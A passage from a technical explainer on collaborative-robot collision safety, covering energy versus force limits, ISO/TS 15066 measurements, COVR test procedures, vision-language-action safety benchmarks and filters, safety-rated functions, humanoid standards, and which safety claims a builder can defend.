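Their results also show that the arm's energy is a good guide to harm when the head is trapped, but not when it is free to move. At 2 m/s, the bench arm carries 24 J and the 2,350 kg robot, with an effective mass of 1,870 kg, carries 3,740 J. For a free head of about 4 kg, the spring model gives the heavy robot a peak force only about 15% higher than the bench arm's, because the head moves away. A trapped head can't move away, so it has to absorb the extra energy. In their simulations of a trapped head at 2 m/s, the force on the upper jaw was 1.2 kN for the light research arm and 23.6 kN for the heavy robot.

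A single energy limit for the whole head wouldn't work well either. In the cited drop tests, foreheads usually survived blows below 50 J, though another study found a fracture at 37 J. The upper jaw could break at about 2 J, according to the spring calculation above.

### Harm that takes almost no energy

A robot can tip over a mug with a few hundredths of a joule. If the mug holds 250 g of water at 90 °C, the water gives off nearly 58,000 J as it cools to skin temperature. The controller's energy tank counts mechanical work, so its total includes the push but not the heat. Pressing a button with 5 N through 4 mm takes 0.02 J, and the button might start a machine with someone's arm inside it. Opening a gripper also takes almost no energy, however much harm the load does when it falls.

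Test designers have begun to cover harms that an energy limit misses. *SafeStage* (2026) describes two simulated benchmarks. OopsieVerse tracks mechanical, heat and fluid damage to objects, and SafeManip checks for safe release, containment and contamination. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts hazards for vision-language-action models into 13 categories. Excessive force is one, and others include getting too close to something hot and doing steps in the wrong order.

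Some motions are dangerous only because of their context. *HazardArena* (2026) builds pairs of scenes with the same layout and the same required movement, one safe and one unsafe. In its example, a robot that correctly hands a knife to a baby has failed on safety. Because the movements match, any limit on force, speed or energy that allows one will also allow the other. *HazardArena* also found that further training on only safe examples could make a model better at handling objects, and therefore at completing the unsafe tasks, without teaching it when to refuse.

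Energy limits also miss the harm from long, gentle contact. Zanella and colleagues note that a person who carries loads together with a robot, or guides its arm by hand for hours, may strain muscles and joints. Neither collision limits nor the current standards address this strain.

### Energy that harms nobody

The opposite mistake is to restrict a robot when no one is there. Suppose the bench arm has to press a pin into a hole with 200 N over 2 cm, which takes 4 J. A budget of 0.52 J would stop the pin after 2.6 mm, even when the worker is away and the limit protects no one.

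The loss of speed can be large. A Panda arm that can't tell body parts apart or rule out trapping has to assume that any contact will trap a person's face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limits it to about 0.10 m/s. For contact with a hand that is free to move, with the arm's effective mass calculated for each pose, the average limit was 2.2 m/s. Moving one metre takes ten seconds at 0.10 m/s and about half a second at the arm's top speed of 2 m/s.

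A robot's slowness is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, to the extent that people who find the robot too slow to be useful are tempted to raise its limits. A limit that relaxes only when the area is empty is easier to tolerate.

### What an energy limit does well

None of this is a reason to drop the energy limit. It puts a ceiling on the worst blow without any knowledge of who or what the arm will hit. If the arm and its motors together can supply no more than E, then tissue of stiffness k can never feel more than

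F = √(2kE)

whatever the posture of the person and whether or not they can recoil. With E at 0.52 J, the hand's tissue feels at most 280 N and the chest's at most about 160 N, both within the ISO limits for a short blow. The face, which has the same stiffness as the hand in the ISO table, could still feel 280 N, more than four times its limit of 65 N. So the ceiling is real, but one figure for E won't make every contact painless.

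Zanella and colleagues make several points in favour of energy. It combines the size and duration of a force in one number, and it can serve as an overall budget when a designer doesn't know the shape of the contact or the softness of the tissue. Injury thresholds also vary less from person to person than reports of pain do, and energy limits fit naturally with passivity.

The argument about unknown tissue is weaker than it looks. It holds if the builder takes the limit directly from injury data in joules, but such data hardly exist for mild injuries. A builder who starts from a pain limit in newtons has to divide by the stiffness to get joules, as in the calculation above, so the limit still depends on the uncertain properties of the tissue. The more convincing advantage of an energy limit is that it works in the dark, with a dirty camera lens, or when the robot has never detected the person.

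### A safeguard for each gap

The table can serve as a checklist for a particular workplace.

| Harm | Further safeguard | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Trapping | Wide clearances, a force limit, the speed for a hand that can't recoil | Someone moves the bench |
| Pressing with a nearly straight arm | A ban on that pose, collision detection | Wrong pose limits, a high detection threshold |
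| Edges and points | Pressure limits, rounded parts, tool covers | The cover comes off, or the job needs the edge |
| Blows to the head or neck | Paths well below head height, low speed | A worker bends down to look |
| Hot liquid, dropped loads, wrong switches | Lids, grippers that hold without power, switch guards, rules based on scene understanding | The robot misreads the scene |
| Needless slowness | Separation monitoring | The sensor misses a person |
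| Contact that the task doesn't need | A collision filter | Gaps or delays in the map of obstacles |

Soft covers deserve more attention than they get. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that a soft covering can reduce the first peak of force, which collision detection comes too late to prevent. A pad and the tissue behind it act as two springs in series. A pad of 25 N/mm in front of a hand of 75 N/mm gives a combined stiffness of about 19 N/mm, so the bench arm could reach a trapped hand at 0.59 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s with the same peak force of 280 N. The pad has to compress by 11 mm, so a thin layer of foam isn't enough. The pad also doesn't help if an uncovered metal part strikes first.

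Separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when a person comes within a set distance. For the bench arm at 2 m/s, suppose the sensor needs 0.1 seconds to register a person and the arm then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. The arm travels 0.5 m in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.64 m. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is at least 1.14 m away, plus a margin for sensor error. It can work at full speed when everyone is farther away than that, so the strict limits need to apply only within that distance.

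To avoid harms like those involving the knife and the baby, the robot needs some understanding of the scene. *HazardArena* tries two remedies: a vision-language model that checks for danger while the robot runs, and extra training on examples of refusal. Neither is guaranteed to work, because both are learned.

#### Steering around obstacles

A collision filter tries to prevent contact altogether. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one that works on top of an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. Depth sensors produce a map of which parts of the workspace are occupied. From the map, the program calculates a function h that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space, by solving Poisson's equation:

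∇²h = f, with f negative everywhere

The result is a smooth measure of how clear each point is. The filter then applies the barrier rule that Michel and colleagues used on an energy tank, with h in place of the remaining energy. It picks the joint speeds that are closest to the requested ones while satisfying the rule at several hundred points on the arm and anything it is holding.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles. They compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm, and with a version of their own filter that ignores the object in the gripper.

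| Share of runs (%) | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA, ignoring the held object | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 91.2 |
| Task completed | 49.1 | 68.1 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Both | 18.3 | 54.4 | 38.0 | 52.1 |

Collision avoidance rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and much of that gain came from protecting the held object. This matters at the bench, where the metal part is likely to reach a hand first. However, the filter didn't produce more runs that were both safe and successful than VLSA did. In the tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5% with no filter to 39.0% with the filter, partly because the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching.

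In a simulation with noiseless sensors, collisions still happened in nearly 9% of runs. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these to undetected obstacles, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and quirks of the simulator. They state that the guarantee holds only if the map never underestimates an obstacle. On a real Franka arm, the filter kept the arm clear of clutter, a ball and a person who repeatedly reached in, but this was a demonstration with no count of failures.

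Even with a perfect map, the arm may also be unable to avoid a fast-moving obstacle in time. The real system recalculated h 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates.

Unfamiliar scenes make all of this harder. *ForesightSafety-VLA* includes separate tests for changed lighting, a shifted camera, hidden objects and misleading patches placed in view. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks beside a simulated person, some of which require the model to interpret a hand together with the object it holds. Tests like these are a sensible minimum before a builder relies on a camera to keep a hand safe.

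The real VLPSA system could miss the worker's hand in two ways. The program erases everything inside a box around the target from the map so that the arm can grasp the target, which could remove a hand reaching for the same object too. The program also discards any sensor readings within a small margin of the arm, because it treats them as part of the arm. A hand that the arm is already touching falls inside that margin, so the filter may not detect a person the arm has trapped.

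## Measuring the finished robot and stating what has been shown

So far, the bench arm's speed limits all come from the ISO formula, which leaves out the robot's sensors and control software. A real arm detects the collision, brakes and sometimes backs away, so a builder has to measure how hard it hits.

### Calculated and measured forces

ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about which limit applies in the common case where the arm hits a trapped hand and backs off within half a second. One passage defines quasi-static contact only by whether the body part is trapped, while another also requires the contact to last a long time. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, worked out what different readings would permit for a hand and for a back. They then drove four commercial arms (a Franka, a KUKA iiwa, a Techman TM5 and a Universal Robots UR10e) into a fixed measuring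 device. The table gives the results for the Franka arm and the hand.

| Reading of the specification | Force limit (N) | Permitted speed (m/s) | Force near the base (N) | Force 20 cm further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short blow to a free hand | 280 | 1.29 | Not run, over 500 expected | Not run, over 500 expected |
| Short blow to an immovable hand, arm's mass from the rule of thumb | 280 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
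| Short blow to an immovable hand, arm's mass calculated for its pose | 280 | 0.55 | 413 | 347 |
| Trapped hand, limit for trapping | 140 | Found by measuring | – | – |
| Trapped hand, limit for a short blow | 280 | Found by measuring | – | – |

The more exact mass gave the worse prediction because it was lower than the rule-of-thumb mass (2.9 kg instead of 5.5 kg). The formula therefore allowed a higher speed, and the force exceeded the limit by 133 N.

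For the other arms, the team used the rule of thumb and an immovable hand. Near the base, the TM5 hit with 427 N, 147 N more than calculated, and the KUKA hit with 368 N. Kirschner and colleagues write that the UR10e also exceeded the calculated force by more than 100 N, but their table lists 316 N, an excess of 36 N. Further from the base, the three arms hit with 230 to 292 N at the same speeds.

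For the back, the formula was mostly too cautious instead and would have slowed the arms needlessly. A builder therefore can't correct it with a single safety factor. Kirschner and colleagues advise against using it at all for short blows to a trapped body part.

#### Maps of the collision force

Svarny and colleagues measured how collision force varies with position by driving two robot arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, down onto a measuring device 934 times. At the same speed, the force could more than double between parts of the workspace, and it was greatest low down and near the base. They fitted a formula to these data, which they call a collision-force map, that predicts the force from distance to the base, height and speed.

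Measurements at nine positions and three speeds were enough to fit a map. At the other positions and speeds, the map underestimated the force by at most 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the KUKA, so the team suggests adding 10% to every prediction. They don't expect a map to be accurate for another robot, another point on the same arm or another direction.

After the blow, the UR10e bounced back, while the KUKA kept oscillating against the device. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports a later set of 2,250 impacts on three robots, which showed that the type of stop, the direction and the padding all change the force. In some cases, an arm could move at four times the speed given by the ISO formula and stay within the force limit.

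### A collision measurement, step by step

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 describes the measuring method in an informative annex, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). A more detailed procedure for a body part that can move away is COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), from a European project on robot safety. Its main steps are:

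1. From the risk assessment, list the points where the robot could hit someone, the body part at risk and the surface that would touch it.
2. Fit the instrument with a spring and pad that match the body part. For a hand, these are a 75 N/mm spring and a firm 7 mm pad. For the back, they are a 35 N/mm spring and a softer 14 mm pad.
3. Fix the instrument square to the robot's path, on a support at least 20 times as stiff as the spring.
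4. Warm up the robot for an hour, with its final tool, load, program and safety settings. Switch off any protective measure that is not safety-rated.
5. Run the robot into the instrument three times at its planned speed. Record the force at least 1,000 times a second, and the pressure with a fresh sensor foil each time.
6. Read the peak force and pressure in the first half second and compare them with the limits for a short blow. If the body part could be trapped, compare the force after that with the lower limit for trapping.

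The highest of the three results decides whether the robot passes. An average can be under the limit even when some blows exceed it. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) presents 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s as evidence that its method is safe. The average force was 98 N, under the 140 N limit, but the standard deviation was 44 N. If the forces followed a bell curve, about one blow in six would have exceeded the limit.

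#### Correcting the reading

A fixed instrument can't recoil as a free hand would, so it reads too high for a free body part. COVR multiplies the peak force and pressure by

R = √(m_H / (m_H + m_R)), with m_R = 2TF / (πv)

Here m_H is the mass of the body part, F is the peak force, T is the time from first contact to the peak, and v is the robot's speed at first contact. The second expression estimates the robot's effective mass from the impact.

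The result depends heavily on the mass chosen for the hand. COVR uses 5 kg, while the ISO table gives 0.6 kg. For the 12 kg bench arm, a 500 N reading becomes about 270 N with COVR's value and about 110 N with ISO's. COVR's value is more cautious and accounts for a worker who is gripping something. If the arm could pin the hand against the bench, the builder should use the full 500 N.

A different correction applies when the instrument's stiffness doesn't match the body part's. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, finds the force at which the instrument has absorbed as much energy as the body part would at its limit. It counts only the energy absorbed after the robot has detected the collision, at a force F_D. For a body part that acts as a single spring, the new limit is

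F_new = √(F_D² + (k_device / k_body) × (F_max² − F_D²))

Suppose a forearm has a stiffness of 40 N/mm and a force limit of 320 N, and the robot detects a collision at 50 N. On an instrument with a combined spring and pad stiffness of 25 N/mm, the reading must stay below about 255 N. IFA warns that conversions between very different stiffnesses may not make biomechanical sense. It also recommends at least one measurement with a hard instrument and one with a soft one, because the robot's control system responds differently to each.

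### Choosing test motions for a learned policy

COVR's procedure assumes a finished program with a known path, but a learned policy has no fixed path. The policy may also slow down or steer away when a measuring instrument is on the bench, because its training probably never included one.

The builder can log the robot's speed, pose and load over several hundred ordinary and disturbed runs of the policy, estimate how hard the robot would hit at each moment, and replay the worst moments against the instrument. The result applies only to the behaviour logged from that version of the policy.

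The builder can instead test the limits without the policy. A scripted motion drives the arm into the instrument at the highest speed the safety-rated functions allow, with the heaviest load and in the poses that produce the most force. The elbow needs its own tests, since it can hit someone too. If the robot passes in the worst case, the result covers any policy that runs under the same limits.

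Testing the hard limits also saves time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and 5.2 hours for three points and two body parts. COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program, and every retraining changes a learned policy. An assessor may still want some tests of each new version, but a team that retrains every week can hardly repeat every test.

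Replayed and scripted motions do not reproduce what the policy does after contact, such as moving its target further away. To measure the force after the initial contact, the script should hold the target as far beyond the instrument as the policy's commands allow.

If the robot has no safety-rated limit on the energy of a blow, COVR requires a test at maximum speed. The bench arm's maximum speed is 2 m/s, and the formula predicts a force of about 1,900 N on an immovable hand at that speed. The device that Svarny and colleagues used measures only up to 500 N.

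### When a limit counts as a safety function

A limit counts as a safety function only if every part that enforces it, from the sensor to the brake, meets a required reliability. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, defines five performance levels for this reliability.

| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures, at least | Examples from the 2025 robot standards |
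|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | – |
| b | 100,000 hours | Safety functions of Class I robots |
| c | About 330,000 hours | Emergency stop |
| d | 1 million hours | Safety functions of most Class II robots, protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10 million hours | – |

The levels for individual functions are defaults from ISO 10218-2, as listed in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer can choose a different level but has to justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that the new edition of ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to provide over 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in 2011.

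The two robot classes are new in ISO 10218-1. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives three conditions for Class I: the arm's moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, its tool moves at no more than 250 mm/s, and it can't push with more than 50 N. The arm must be unable to exceed these limits even with its safety functions off. All other industrial robots are in Class II. The bench arm is in Class II because it has 18 kg of moving parts and a top speed of 2 m/s. A speed limit in software can't move it to Class I.

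#### An energy tank in ordinary code

An energy tank written as ordinary control code has no performance level. The chain from its sensors to its code can't have a higher performance level than its weakest part. In an example from Ferraro and colleagues, a robot stop at level b in series with a gripper stop at level c reaches level b at most.

Years of trouble-free use wouldn't give the tank a rating either. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, a builder would need about 3 million hours without one, or over 340 years for a single robot. Engineers instead reach such figures through design, using rated components, self-checks and often a second channel that takes over if the first fails.

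In a collision test under COVR's rules, the builder therefore has to switch the tank off, and an arm that can pass only with the tank on fails the test. The tank is still worth running in daily use because it can soften many impacts, but the risk assessment can't depend on it.

A builder who wants an energy limit to count as a safety measure could run the tank on a safety-rated controller with safety-rated sensor readings. Some arms already have related functions. One of the UR10e's safety presets, which Svarny and colleagues used in their later tests, caps power at 200 W and momentum at 10 kg·m/s. A 12 kg mass with that momentum moves at 0.83 m/s and has about 4.2 J of kinetic energy. These limits are much looser than a tank of 1 J with a flow limit of 10 W.

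In the European Union, a machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, so a builder should check that this status carries over.

### Robots that have to balance

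Cutting the power is a common way to stop a robot arm, but it may make a humanoid fall on someone. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. When ISO proposed a standard for industrial robots that balance actively, it noted that no such standard existed or was in development.

ISO still lists that standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under review. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* reported that it had no publication date. Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would mean publication around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A separate part on integrating these robots into a workplace will follow. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer can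 say that it follows a draft, but not that its humanoid meets the standard.

China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Even at that speed, a 50 kg humanoid that walked into someone's chest with its whole mass behind the blow would exert a force of about 370 N by the ISO formula, well over the 280 N limit. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the government also opened a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety.

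### What a builder may claim

An energy limit should be checked with measurements from outside the controller, because a wrong torque reading would also make the controller's own energy record wrong. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a good test of this kind, in which a robot with a run-time limit on its kinetic energy struck pendulums of several masses. The energy of each pendulum stayed below the limit. The masses covered a range around the arm's effective mass of 4.3 kg, which matters because an elastic collision transfers the most energy when the two masses are equal. A less elastic collision transfers less, so the pendulum's energy can understate the arm's. The team also measured forces on simulated trapped body parts, five times for each combination of body part and tool, and none exceeded its limit.

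The table sets out what a builder can claim for each method.

| Method | Claim that may be made | Assumptions | Evidence needed | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | This policy used a stated average and maximum energy in these tests | Robot, task and surroundings stay like those tested | Energy and force logs from many runs, compared with a policy trained without the penalty | Energy use rises after a change in the task, controller or surroundings |
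| Learned constraint | Average cost stayed within the budget in these tests, and a stated share of runs exceeded it | As above, and the cost measures the harm that matters | Average, spread and worst run, including in unfamiliar situations | The average goes over budget, or a rare run has a very high cost |
| Energy tank | The motors add no more than a stated energy between refills, whatever the policy commands | Accurate readings, correct code, and all motor work counted | A proof that matches the code, tests with random commands, and an outside measurement of energy | Measured energy exceeds the tank's record, or the tank stays full while the motors work |
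| Safety-rated speed or force limit | The robot stops when it crosses the limit, with a stated failure rate, and the measured blows were within the ISO limits | Correct settings, with the same tool, load and contact points as in the tests | The manufacturer's rating, and collision measurements with unrated measures off | A blow exceeds its limit, or the robot crosses the set value without stopping |

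A typical overclaim for the bench arm would be: "The arm has a 0.5 J energy tank, so it can't hurt anyone." The tank doesn't limit energy from gravity or a person's push, and even 0.5 J can hurt through a sharp corner. A defensible statement, with invented test results, would be:

"Between refills, the motors can add at most 0.5 J to the arm if the sensors are accurate and the code works as tested. The tank has no performance level. With the tank off and a safety-rated speed limit of 0.15 m/s, the highest force on an immovable hand was 131 N, below the limit of 140 N. We tested six contact points, three times each, with the padded gripper and a rounded 3 kg part. We did not test blows to the head, falling loads or other tools."
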